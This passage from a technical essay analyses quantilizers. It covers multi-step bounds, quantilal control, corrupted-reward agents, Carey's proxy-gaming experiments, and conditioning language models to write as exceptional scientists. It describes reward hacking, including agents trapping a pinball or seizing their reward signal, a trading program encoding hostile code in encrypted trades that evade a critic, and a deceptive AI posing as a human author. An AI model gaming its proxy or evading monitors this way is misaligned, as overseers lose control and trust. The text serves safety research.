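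The two methods differ when the task allows some mistakes. If 15 correct decisions out of 20 are enough, about one person in 48 succeeds, so a quantilizer over whole plans needs a multiplier of only 48. The step-by-step agent at q = 0.5 still gets all 20 right, with a multiplier of a million. Raising q to 2/3 lowers its multiplier to about 3,300 and gives it a 62% chance of success. For the same chance, the whole-plan quantilizer needs a multiplier of about 30.

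A longer task can also make catastrophes rarer, which helps if causing one takes more specific decisions than completing the task does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* suggests that an agent may need a very deliberate sequence of actions to seize control of its own reward signal, in which case few policies would do it. But many disasters take only one bad decision, and for those, a longer task only worsens the bound.

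### A million ordinary trades

Taylor's trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and its base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each trade in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale, and runs the file as a program after a million trades. If the trades happen to spell out the source code of a hostile superintelligence, running the file launches it.

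A million one-minute decisions would take about ten years at normal exchange hours, and each trade would look ordinary. A coin flip makes the same choice as the program half the time, so the density ratio for each minute is 2. But the whole sequence has a base probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has about 301,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

Taylor didn't think quantilizing each minute independently would lead to this outcome. If the program ranks each trade by that minute's profit, nothing steers it toward the harmful file. The danger is greater if it ranks trades by their long-run consequences. With two equally likely options, q = 0.5 keeps only the better one, so a program that looks far enough ahead becomes a maximizer over all possible sequences of trades. It would then spell out the code if launching the superintelligence would raise its long-run profits.

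The same thing can happen without any hidden computer. A program that buys every minute ends up with a million more shares than it started with, while a coin-flipping trader ends within about 2,000 shares of the starting point 95% of the time. Here too, the density ratio for each minute is only 2.

### What additive costs buy

Taylor also considered an extra assumption, that hidden costs are *additive*. Each step has its own cost, which depends only on the action at that step, and the cost of the run is the sum. The expected cost of each step is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, so the same holds for the total:

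E[Σ c(aₜ)] ≤ (1/q) · Eγ[Σ c(aₜ)].

The left side is the agent's expected total, and Eγ is the expectation under the base distribution. The bound no longer depends on the number of steps. In the two games, the multiplier for the agent that plays separately falls back to 8, and the agent keeps its higher winnings. The trading program at q = 0.5 can cause at most twice the expected harm of a coin-flipping trader, even after a million trades.

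This assumption is sensible when the harms are separate. For example, if a customer service program answers a thousand unrelated complaints, a rude reply mostly harms the customer who receives it. The assumption fails for the trading program because no single trade does any damage. A coin-flipping trader would almost never launch the superintelligence, so the additive bound implies that the program's expected harm is also almost zero, even if the program is certain to launch it.

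Taylor's intuition was that quantilizing each decision independently is usually safe. The open problem was to find a constraint that allows this but forbids the sequence that encodes a hostile program.

### Penalties attached to states

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed a partial answer called *quantilal control*. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The agent knows these probabilities and the reward for each state. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

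Kosoy adds an unknown penalty for being in each state, which is never negative. The designer knows only that the penalty averages at most η when a trusted policy, such as a person's, is in control. As in Taylor's adversarial derivation, the agent prepares for the worst penalties that fit this limit. The worst case puts the whole penalty on whichever state the agent visits most often relative to the trusted policy, so the agent's guarantee is

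expected reward − η · max over states of (agent's share of time there ÷ trusted policy's share of time there),

with later time counting for less, as it does for rewards. If a human trader spends 2% of the time deep in debt and the program spends 10%, the multiplier is at least 5. It doesn't grow with every decision the program makes.

The *quantilal* policy is the one with the highest guarantee. Kosoy proved that such a policy always exists and that it can depend on the current state and time alone, or on the state alone if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. An algorithm based on linear programming finds it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing here isn't fundamentally harder than optimizing. There is no longer a simple recipe like "sample from the top tenth",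 because an agent may have to pass through one state to reach another and so can't freely choose how much time to spend in each.

Kosoy's penalties still add up over time, and each one depends only on the current state, so what the constraint catches depends on how the state is defined. Suppose the state is just the program's latest trade. If the hostile code has roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones, spread evenly, the program spends about as much time in each state as a coin-flipping trader does. Its multiplier is then close to 1, and the constraint misses the attack. If the state is the number of shares held, the constraint catches a program that buys every minute, because a coin-flipping trader almost never accumulates a million shares. To reliably catch the hostile code, the state has to include the contents of the file. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files, and an algorithm that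 takes polynomial time in that number would be too slow to use.

A related method works for agents that learn by trial and error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize an agent for visiting a different mix of states and actions from a trusted policy. The more common action penalty measures only how unusual each choice is in the state where the agent makes it, so it does not always reflect where a series of choices leads. Their experiments included simulated traffic control, pandemic response and blood sugar regulation, and the penalty on states and actions improved true performance in all of them. In some environments, the researchers struggled to tune the action penalty so that it prevented cheating but still allowed real improvement.

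The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues prefer depends on the agent's average density ratio, while Kosoy's depends on the largest, so theirs penalizes a very unusual state less if the agent seldom goes there. They also assume that the true reward is a sum over states and actions, so their method has the same difficulty with a harmful file unless the state records it.

Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy may also prevent it from finding legitimate improvements. To avoid this, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that uses no trusted policy. The agent forecasts how it would behave if it learned from a new experience and if it did not. It discards the experience if its current estimate of value is lower for the first forecast. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agent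 performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. However, the method needs an initial set of experiences without cheating, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's value estimates are.

### When some rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues also studied quantilization over many steps. Their simple agent picks a high-reward state at random and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states display a false reward, this agent loses at most about 0.06 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. This assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state, which is rarely possible.

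Extending the method to pick at random among high-scoring *policies* may not help if a single corrupt state displays a very high reward and the agent can reach it by many routes. Most of the high-scoring policies may then pass through that state, so a random choice among them only changes the route to the same false reward.

The general agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* avoids this by considering policies that get their rewards from different states. Each policy has its own set of states, with no overlap between sets, and earns an average reward of at least δ from its set. Every state in the set has to contribute at least an equal share of δ. The agent picks one state at random from all the sets combined and follows the policy that the state belongs to. If the sets contain N states in total and at most m states are corrupt, its average loss per step is at most

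1 − δ(1 − m/N).

With N = 100, m = 5 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.525. If the agent has to travel between rewards and can spend only a tenth of its time collecting them, δ can't exceed 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9 even if every reward is genuine. The bound is this high partly because the proof compares the agent with a perfect score of 1, which no policy could reach in such a world. Any bound below 1 is still an improvement, because an ordinary reward maximizer can lose nearly everything in the worst case.

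Nobody could run this agent on a problem of realistic size, because it has to evaluate every policy. A grid of 25 squares with five possible actions in each has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies, not counting those that choose actions at random.

Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid where the agent can stay put, so their results illustrate the simple case. One square displays a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. One, two or four goal squares are worth 0.9 each, and empty squares are worth 0.1. The table shows average true reward after a million steps for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and for quantilizers with three reward thresholds.

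| Goal squares | Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false reward, however many goals there were. The quantilizers did much better when genuine solutions outnumbered the false one, but their results varied a lot from run to run, and no threshold was best in every case.

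### Move 37

Go provides a real example of how rare a good step can be. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000, a figure also given on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* web page. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It is a prediction by a system that had studied expert games, not a count of how often people play the move.

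If the figure is right, a quantilizer based on human play needs q = 1 in 10,000 to make this move reliably. A plan that needs several equally unlikely steps is far rarer. The last column shows how low the catastrophe rate would have to be to keep the worst-case risk at 1%.

| Steps as rare as move 37 | Solution rate | Cost multiplier | Catastrophe rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁴ | 1 in a million |
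| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 10⁸ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 10¹² | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²² |

These numbers assume the steps are independent. But someone who finds the first surprising step may understand the idea behind it and be more likely to find the next. If each later step had a 1 in 100 chance, the solution rate for a three-step plan would be 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a trillion.

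The table also applies only to tasks that require such steps, and beating Lee didn't. Other professionals had beaten him with more conventional moves, so the solution rate for winning a game was much higher than 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which won him the only game AlphaGo lost.

Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Dividing a task into checked steps may therefore have a drawback, since a reviewer who had to approve every move might well have vetoed this one.

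The move did no harm because AlphaGo looked for the play most likely to win, and winning is the whole aim of Go. The hidden harm of every legal move is zero, and multiplying zero by 10,000 still gives zero. DeepMind could even drop the human examples in the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and became stronger still.

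## Three control tasks learned from human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Unlike in Go, the score in these games leaves out part of the goal. The quantilizers beat a proxy maximizer in all three games, but there was only one game where they clearly beat an agent that only imitated the players.

### The games and the agents

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and has to reach a finish line on the right-hand one. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling over. Video Pinball is an Atari game. The agents in all three tasks learned from a flawed proxy score.

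| Game | Proxy score | True reward | What the maximizer did | Human trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until the finish | Stayed on the right hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | 1 per step, plus distance moved | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there | 380 |

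A trajectory is a recording of one complete attempt. Carey played Mountain Car. Carey and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours in total, using six keys to push each of three joints in either direction. Their separate trajectory counts add up to 3,735, a hundred fewer than the reported total. The pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, an existing dataset of human play.

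To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the trajectories by proxy score, kept the best fraction q and trained a neural network on those to predict the player's move in each situation, a technique called *behavioral cloning*. Carey trained the imitator the same way, but on all the trajectories. The maximizers learned by trial and error to increase the proxy score, using standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

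These quantilizers select complete attempts, so their multiplier shouldn't compound from step to step. But the network only approximates the selected play, and in Hopper it also averages the actions in that play. If players pushed a joint forward 30% of the time in some situation and otherwise left it alone, the trained agent applies a force of 0.3. No player could have done that, because the keys allowed only a full push or none. The 1/q bound doesn't cover actions with a base probability of zero, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to this agent.

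### What the quantilizers achieved

In all three games, the maximizer got a high proxy score but a low true reward, and the quantilizers got a higher true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q did about as well as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

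Carey's description of the method gives q as between 0.125 and 0.5, but the chart of results shows values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The chart is probably right, since the discussion of Hopper also refers to q = 0.01.

Hopper suits a quantilizer because players who leaned further forward tended to perform better. The proxy score becomes misleading only when an agent leans much further than people do, so the top 1% of human attempts by proxy score were also better than average by the true measure. Even in this favorable case, a clear gain required strong selection.

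In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case for a quantilizer, because its hidden penalty can only lower the true reward, as Taylor's bound requires, whereas the other two games allow hidden benefits. But a quantilizer can do worse than an imitator even without getting a lower proxy score. In pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise even the proxy score, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce what made the best games good.

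### Nine, 38 and four examples

One likely reason is that very few trajectories remain to learn from at q = 0.01. The table also gives the chance that the full set of recordings includes at least one solution to a rarer task.

| Game | Trajectories kept at q = 0.1 | Trajectories kept at q = 0.01 | Chance of a solution if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a solution if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
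| Mountain Car | 90 | 9 | 8.6% | 0.09% |
| Hopper | 384 | 38 | 32% | 0.4% |
| Video Pinball | 38 | 4 | 3.7% | 0.04% |

The pinball network trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 512 examples, or about 5 million examples in total. At q = 0.01, these were all drawn from four games. A network can easily learn what happened in those games without learning to play well in a new one.

If nobody in the recordings solves the task, the quantilizer trains only on failures. When partial progress earns points, it trains on the best failures, and a network might generalize from those. But if a solution scores 1 and everything else scores 0, as in the cancer project, all the failures tie, and the quantilizer can't select the better ones.

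The only quantilizer that clearly beat imitation had about 38 examples. Collecting 38 solutions to a task that people solve once in a million attempts would require recording about 38 million attempts. Even at the rate of Hopper's two players, who produced nearly a thousand attempts an hour, that would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time play. Hopper attempts lasted less than four seconds on average, and hard problems usually take longer.

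So few examples are also weak evidence about safety. If an inspector finds nothing harmful in the kept trajectories, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of such play is about 8% for 38 trajectories, 28% for nine and 53% for four.

### Which strategy has the best guarantee

Carey also worked out what happens to Taylor's theorem when an action's true value is its proxy score plus a *hidden reward* that may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that human behavior has an average hidden reward of at least −k. The best strategy then depends on whether the hidden reward has an upper limit, a lower limit or neither.

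With an upper limit of c, quantilization has the best guarantee. The proof treats every action as falling short of c by some amount that is never negative. People fall short by at most k + c on average, so the quantilizer falls short by at most (k + c)/q. Its average hidden reward is therefore at least

c − (k + c)/q = −k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term is the same deduction for hidden benefits as in the cancer project.

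Suppose instead that the hidden reward can't fall below −c but has no upper limit. The adversary can put the maximum harm on every action the quantilizer keeps and offset it with huge benefits on the actions it discards. People still do well on average, but the quantilizer causes the full harm of c. A maximizer can't cause more harm than that and has a higher proxy score, so its guarantee is better. Imitation may be better still, because an imitator also gets the benefits. Carey's proof treats every other strategy as a mixture of imitation and something else, and shows that the mixture's guarantee can't exceed the larger of the imitator's and the maximizer's.

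If harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee. An agent that departs from human behavior must take some action more often than people do and another less often. The adversary can assign a harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized so that they cancel out for people but leave a net harm for the agent. Scaling up both makes that net harm as large as the adversary likes.

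The investment program from the first section shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Its fund managers average a score of 76.1 and a hidden cost of k = 20 (in thousands of dollars).

| Possible hidden reward | Guarantee for imitation | Guarantee at q = 0.5 | Guarantee for the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without limit, no benefits | 56.1 | 72.2 | −19,100 |
| Harm without limit, benefits up to 60 | 56.1 | 12.2 | −79,040 |
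| Harm up to 300, benefits without limit | 56.1 | −187.8 | 600 |
| Harm up to 10,000, benefits without limit | 56.1 | −9,887.8 | −9,100 |
| No limit on either | 56.1 | None | None |

Quantilization does better only in the first row. In this example, if a plan could have more than $56,100 of hidden benefits, plain imitation would have a better guarantee than quantilization with any smaller q.

Taylor's theorem allows an action to be arbitrarily harmful as long as people take it rarely enough to keep the average harm low. A reader of Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), a post on building quantilizers from models that imitate people, suggested otherwise, that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem does need a limit on hidden benefits, and few real tasks have one.

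### Side effects of ordinary actions

Taylor had raised a similar worry in the post on optimality. Small actions can have large consequences much later, so perhaps most ordinary actions are either very good or very bad for the world, and a superintelligence could predict which. When people act, the good and bad effects roughly cancel, but a quantilizer might preserve most of the harm without the benefit.

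Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen harm. The net effect is zero, but Taylor's bound counts only the harm, which averages 500. Dividing by q = 0.5 gives a bound of 1,000, which is the average harm if every action the agent kept were harmful. So even on a task that half of people can solve, the bound is no lower than the worst case.

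The actual risk may be much lower. If an action's remote side effects are unrelated to its score, they still cancel out among the actions the quantilizer keeps. The danger is that the agent can foresee some of these effects and they influence how it ranks actions.

In *When to use quantilization*, a post about the same theorems, Carey considers which assumption fits real tasks. An AI that acts autonomously could cause enormous benefits or harms, so the case with no limits on either seems most apt, and there only imitation is safe in theory. A quantilizer might suit a narrower task if people put everything important into either the score or their demonstrations, and if the agent doesn't make huge unseen benefits rarer. Higher-scoring actions must also improve on imitation enough to justify departing from it.

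Carey's remaining condition is that doing better than a human by some small factor 1/q is enough. A problem that one person in a million solves fails this condition even if it meets the others.

### Limiting the impact outside the task

Taylor's optimality theorem assumes that the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative. Several researchers have proposed ways to use more knowledge of the cost. In terms of Taylor's adversarial derivation, their proposals keep the base distribution unchanged and restrict what the adversary can do.

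Taylor proposed targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only in a restricted domain. Jermyn could not follow the argument for it, because the method seemed to produce the same algorithm under the same condition as ordinary quantilization. Jermyn asked readers where the improvement came from.

One possible answer is that the same algorithm can have a better guarantee if the designer knows more about the costs. Suppose the foundation could describe each research attempt's *side effects*, meaning everything it does to the world apart from curing cancer. Suppose also that hidden harm depends only on those side effects. The adversary can then no longer single out an attempt because it finds a cure. The multiplier becomes the largest value, over all possible side effects e, of

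P(e)/γ(e),

where P(e) is the probability that the quantilizer's attempt has side effects e and γ(e) is the probability that a human attempt does. At q = p, the quantilizer picks a random successful attempt, so the multiplier depends on how unusual the side effects of successful attempts are. The table assumes a solution rate and a catastrophe rate of one in a million.

| Side effects of successful attempts | Multiplier | Worst-case risk of catastrophe |
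|---|---|---|
| The same mix as for human attempts in general | 1 | 1 in a million |
| A kind found in 1% of human attempts | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A kind found in 1 in 10,000 human attempts | 10,000 | 1% |
| A kind found only in successful attempts | 1,000,000 | 1 (vacuous) |

In the middle rows, successful attempts have the same mix of side effects as the other attempts of their kind. If every cure comes from projects that use engineered viruses, and 1% of all projects do, the multiplier is 100 instead of a million.

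This is the most promising of the proposals because it can help a great deal when p is tiny. But it requires a complete description of the side effects that matter, and some knowledge of which ones successful attempts have. The foundation has almost no successful attempts to examine. It could ask experts what a cure would probably involve, but they would be forecasting a kind of project they have never seen.

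A designer who fully trusted the description could go further and have the agent draw a set of side effects at the rate people produce them, then choose the best plan that has those side effects. The agent's multiplier for outside harm would be 1, and it might find a cure that no person would ever find. But it would be a maximizer within each set of side effects, so if the description omitted some kind of harm, nothing would limit how much of that harm the agent caused.

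### Harms that a critic could learn to recognize

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Taylor's constraint was impractical because it covers every possible cost function. No efficient algorithm seemed to satisfy it in general, and designers couldn't train an agent against costs they couldn't access. Christiano suggested considering only cost functions that a program could learn and compute efficiently. Designers could then train a critic to detect costs that the agent incurs much more often than people do, while training the agent to score well without incurring costs the critic can detect.

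Taylor replied that when q isn't too low, a designer can draw many samples from the base distribution and evaluate them. That takes on the order of 1/q samples, or about a million for the cancer project. Christiano had in mind tasks where evaluating that many samples would be too slow and the agent has to search for a good action instead.

Restricting the critic makes training more practical but doesn't remove the lower bound on the multiplier for rare solutions. An agent has to estimate the proxy score to choose well, so a critic of similar ability can probably learn to estimate it too. If the critic uses that score as a cost, the s/p lower bound still applies, and an even chance of curing cancer still requires a multiplier of 500,000.

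Taylor also suggested a version in which the second system bets on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution. This version has the same difficulty, because the second system would bet heavily that a working cure came from the AI.

To avoid this, the designer has to forbid the critic from objecting to success. That amounts to targeted impact again, so the designer must still know which effects are part of the task and which are side effects.

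The restriction also removes protection against harms that a critic can't recognize. For example, the trading program could encrypt the hostile code it writes into the file, provided something later decrypts it. To a critic without the key, the trades would look random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that when a system's own optimization creates an adversary, the adversary may not appear until the optimization is powerful enough. A critic that performs well against weak agents may therefore never have encountered the harms that matter most.

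### Goals with a ceiling

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, looked at how the proxy score and the hidden cost might be related across all available actions. In the favorable case, many actions have a good score and a low cost, and only a few at the very top have a high cost. Even then, a quantilizer can fail if q is so large that it keeps too many mediocre actions, or so small that it keeps only the dangerous ones. In the unfavorable case, every high-scoring action has a high cost, and Armstrong concludes that the designer has chosen a terrible score.

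Armstrong also considered a different cut-off, where the agent picks at random among actions whose *scores* are within some percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only dangerous ones. In the investment example, the best score is 900, so an agent that accepts anything within 10% of it can only choose the market crash.

Capping the score can fix this. If the client counts any profit of $100,000 or more as full success, five plans tie for the maximum, and together those five account for 25% of fund managers' choices. The agent picks among them in the same proportions as the managers do, so it chooses the crash plan only 0.4% of the time.

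Armstrong's own example is an agent whose goal is to make a single paperclip. The designers cap its utility at one paperclip and provide steel, simple machinery for melting and stretching it, and some mechanical arms. They are confident there is a safe way to succeed because they can see how they would do it themselves. If one safe plan exists, many similar ones probably do too, so a random choice among successful plans is likely to be safe.

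This approach is sensible for tasks that people understand. It makes success common by lowering the standard and arranging the surroundings. For a task that people can't do, the designers have no safe plan and don't know which equipment to leave out. The cancer project's score is already capped at 1, for a cure, but its solution rate is still one in a million.

The foundation could lower the ceiling by changing the project's goal to finding a drug that extends patients' lives by a month. If one attempt in a thousand achieved that, the multiplier would fall from a million to a thousand.

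A reader of *When to use quantilization* drew a similar lesson for schools that pay teachers by test scores. With pass/fail grading, good teachers who care about real learning could pass without teaching to the test, although weak teachers would still teach to it. Carey was more cautious, because choosing a random teacher above some threshold works best if total fake performance is limited. Carey saw no argument that it would be, since all the teachers might exploit the test as much as they could.

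### Choosing q from measured error

A quantilizer's designer also has to choose q, which requires estimating the expected error in the score and deciding how much risk to accept. *Embedded Agency* lists how to do this among the method's unsolved problems. Jeremy Gillen proposed measuring how reliable the agent's estimates are and using that to set how hard the agent optimizes.

In Gillen's version, the agent doesn't have a single score for each plan. It has a probability distribution φ over the plan's possible true values, which run from 0 to 1. The designer tests φ on plans that people ordinarily make and gets an upper limit B on its average error. The error for a plan is large when φ gave a low probability to the value the plan turned out to have. If the agent then chooses plans with a density ratio of at most 1/q, its own average error satisfies

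average error + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

where C is a constant that keeps the error from being negative. The agent considers every set of true values consistent with this limit and chooses the policy with the best worst case. A better-tested φ allows a smaller q.

The result is often an ordinary quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the plans with the highest estimates, because those estimates are too uncertain to rely on. In the investment example, this might remove the crash plan altogether, which an ordinary quantilizer never does.

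A rare task needs an extremely accurate test. Taylor's simpler measure of error is an average over human attempts, assumed to be at most k. If a solved task is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0, the formula for the foundation's guarantee gives 1 − k/p at q = p. If k is at least p, all the apparent solutions could be worthless.

Gillen mentions a network that reads handwritten digits, with a theoretical limit of about 16% on its error and a true error of about 1.8%. The table uses these two figures as example values of k.

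| Solution rate p | Guaranteed value if k = 0.16 | Guaranteed value if k = 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.68 | 0.964 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0 |

For the cancer project, k must be below one in a million for the guarantee to be above zero. If each error is all or nothing, showing this takes about 3 million human attempts without an error.

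Gillen's agent could do better than this table if φ were especially reliable for successful attempts. But Gillen suggests that a simple form of φ could become less certain the further a plan is from the training data. On a problem that people almost never solve, the successful attempts are likely to be far from the data, so the agent would tend to avoid them. This is safe, but it makes the agent unlikely to solve the problem.

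The proposal also includes a way to build long plans one action at a time. The agent works out the distribution it wants over complete plans, draws the first action from it, and then draws each later action given the ones already chosen. In the earlier game where a player names two numbers that must add up to at least 1.5, an agent that starts with 0.6 must then name at least 0.9. The multiplier for the whole plan stays at 1/q, unlike when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. This method makes planning easier if the agent can accurately calculate the probabilities of later actions, but it leaves p unchanged.

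Gillen accepts that the agent needs a very tight limit on its error if useful plans are very rare in the base distribution. Gillen also expects people to be tempted to bypass the restriction, since it makes the agent less capable. The temptation would be strong on a one-in-a-million problem, because each time the foundation halves q, down to one in a million, the predicted chance of a cure doubles. The worst-case harm also doubles, but the agent's score doesn't show it.

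## A language model asked to write as an exceptional scientist

Solutions remain just as rare in the base distribution under all of these proposals. A more direct approach is to choose a base distribution in which they are more common. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn prompts a language model trained on human text to answer as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and to describe how that person would do it. The model's plans form the base distribution, and the designer can then change the prompt to specify a more able author.

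Jermyn concludes that asking the model to write as an exceptional scientist makes it more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. A typical good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If the prompt asks for a "good and extremely capable person", the model may perform as well as the best human experts, but the risk of harm rises too. For example, a brilliant biologist might invent something very useful that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Jermyn points out that this problem isn't unique to AI.

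Drawing many samples and keeping the best goes further. The author of the best sample might be a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive today, a real biologist having the best insight of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. This also takes a lot of computing power, because 20 bits of selection require about a million samples. Jermyn thinks training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of that computing power.

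One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't imitate anyone, on tasks where the training distribution is safe and light selection is enough. They were never meant to make generative models safer, in this reader's view, and an unsafe training distribution was likely to matter much more than the statistical tradeoff. That seems right for easy tasks, where 1/q is small. On a one-in-a-million problem, the two concerns are hard to separate because heavy selection can multiply any danger in the training distribution.

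### When conditioning improves the guarantee

Another reader noted that quantilizing is trivial if the training data include scores, because the designer can ask the model for an output that scores in the top 5%. This gives a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Asking for an exceptional scientist selects in a similar way. If a share c of authors fits the description, an ideal predictor makes each of those authors 1/c times as likely, so the prompt alone can multiply expected harm by as much as 1/c. A quantilizer applied afterward raises the total multiplier to as much as 1/(cq).

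The s/p lower bound therefore still holds when measured against ordinary researchers. Conditioning helps only if the designer knows something about the selected authors, such as how often they cause catastrophes.

At q = p, the worst-case risk is h/p, so conditioning lowers it only if p rises by a larger factor than h. Suppose p is one in a million and h is one in 100 million for ordinary researchers, which gives a worst-case risk of 1%. If asking for exceptional ability raises p a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the worst-case risk falls only if h rises less than a hundredfold.

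| Increase in h | New catastrophe rate h | Cost multiplier at q = p | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 times | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% (vacuous) |

The cost multiplier falls from a million to 10,000 in every row, even where the guarantee gets worse.

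Which row applies depends on who causes catastrophes. By Bayes' rule, the worst-case risk changes by the factor

(share of catastrophes caused by exceptional researchers) ÷ (share of cures found by exceptional researchers).

Suppose one researcher in 1,000 is exceptional and this group finds 90% of the cures. If the group also causes 90% of the catastrophes, conditioning on it doesn't lower the worst case. If it causes 9% of them, the worst case falls tenfold. If catastrophes are laboratory accidents that are equally likely for every researcher, the group causes only 0.1% of them and the worst case falls 900-fold. But if a catastrophe requires designing a new virus, exceptional researchers probably cause most of them.

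### Who the model thinks is writing

These calculations assume that the model responds to the prompt by picking out exceptional people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why it might not. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the process that collects training text from the world. A prompt is evidence that certain text has appeared. The predictor infers what kind of world would most likely have produced that text, then predicts what comes next.

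Designers can therefore condition on observations but not directly on facts. They can ask for the text that follows the heading of a famous paper on curing cancer, but they can't require the cure to work, since a fraudulent paper might begin the same way.

Hubinger and colleagues are especially concerned that a model may predict the output of another AI system without its users knowing. This becomes more likely as the request becomes harder for a human to fulfill. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that any given author is an AI posing as a person and able to write anything. If one person in ten could also have written the requested text, the chance that its author is the AI is about one in 100,000. That chance rises to about half if only one person in a million could have written the text, and to 99.9% if only one in a billion could. If the request demands more ability than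 any human has, the AI is the only candidate.

Even so, Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, mainly because prediction is a simple objective and training is therefore more likely to produce a system that really pursues it. To reduce the risk, they propose choosing prompts that make a human author more likely. For the cancer project, that would favor asking for the work of a very good researcher over a cure that no researcher could find.

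### Prediction errors among the rare outputs

A model may also produce strange plans because its predictions are slightly wrong. Training penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what people wrote, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things nobody would write.

*KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio between two distributions, over draws from the first. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If a model copies people perfectly except that it puts one ten-thousandth of its probability on inhuman plans, the KL divergence from people to the model is only about 0.0001 nats, an error too small for most tests to detect.

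This hardly matters for plain imitation. But if human researchers find a cure once in a million attempts, the inhuman plans are a hundred times as common as the cures. If just 1% of those plans get a proxy score as high as a real cure's, half of the apparent cures are fakes that no person would have proposed. In general, if a share ε of the model's outputs are errors of this kind, the worst-case risk is about (h + ε)/q. At q = one in a million, keeping that risk under 1% requires ε to be below one in 100 million, even if h is zero.

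A much better predictor has the problem described earlier, that one person's behavior leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. Suppose the predictor gives 99.9% probability to a single plan. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer still chooses that plan at least 99% of the time. For it to choose something else more often than not, q has to be below 0.002, and those other choices all come from the remaining 0.1% of the predictor's probability. That 0.1% may reflect flaws in the predictor more than indecision in the person.

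One suggestion is for the person to act randomly on purpose, though it isn't clear how anyone would do that usefully. A more promising one is to vary the person's circumstances. The predictor could work out what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or the person had just thought of a random word. The reasoning is that people often fail to choose a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad, so a random word might prompt a researcher to think of the idea behind a cure.

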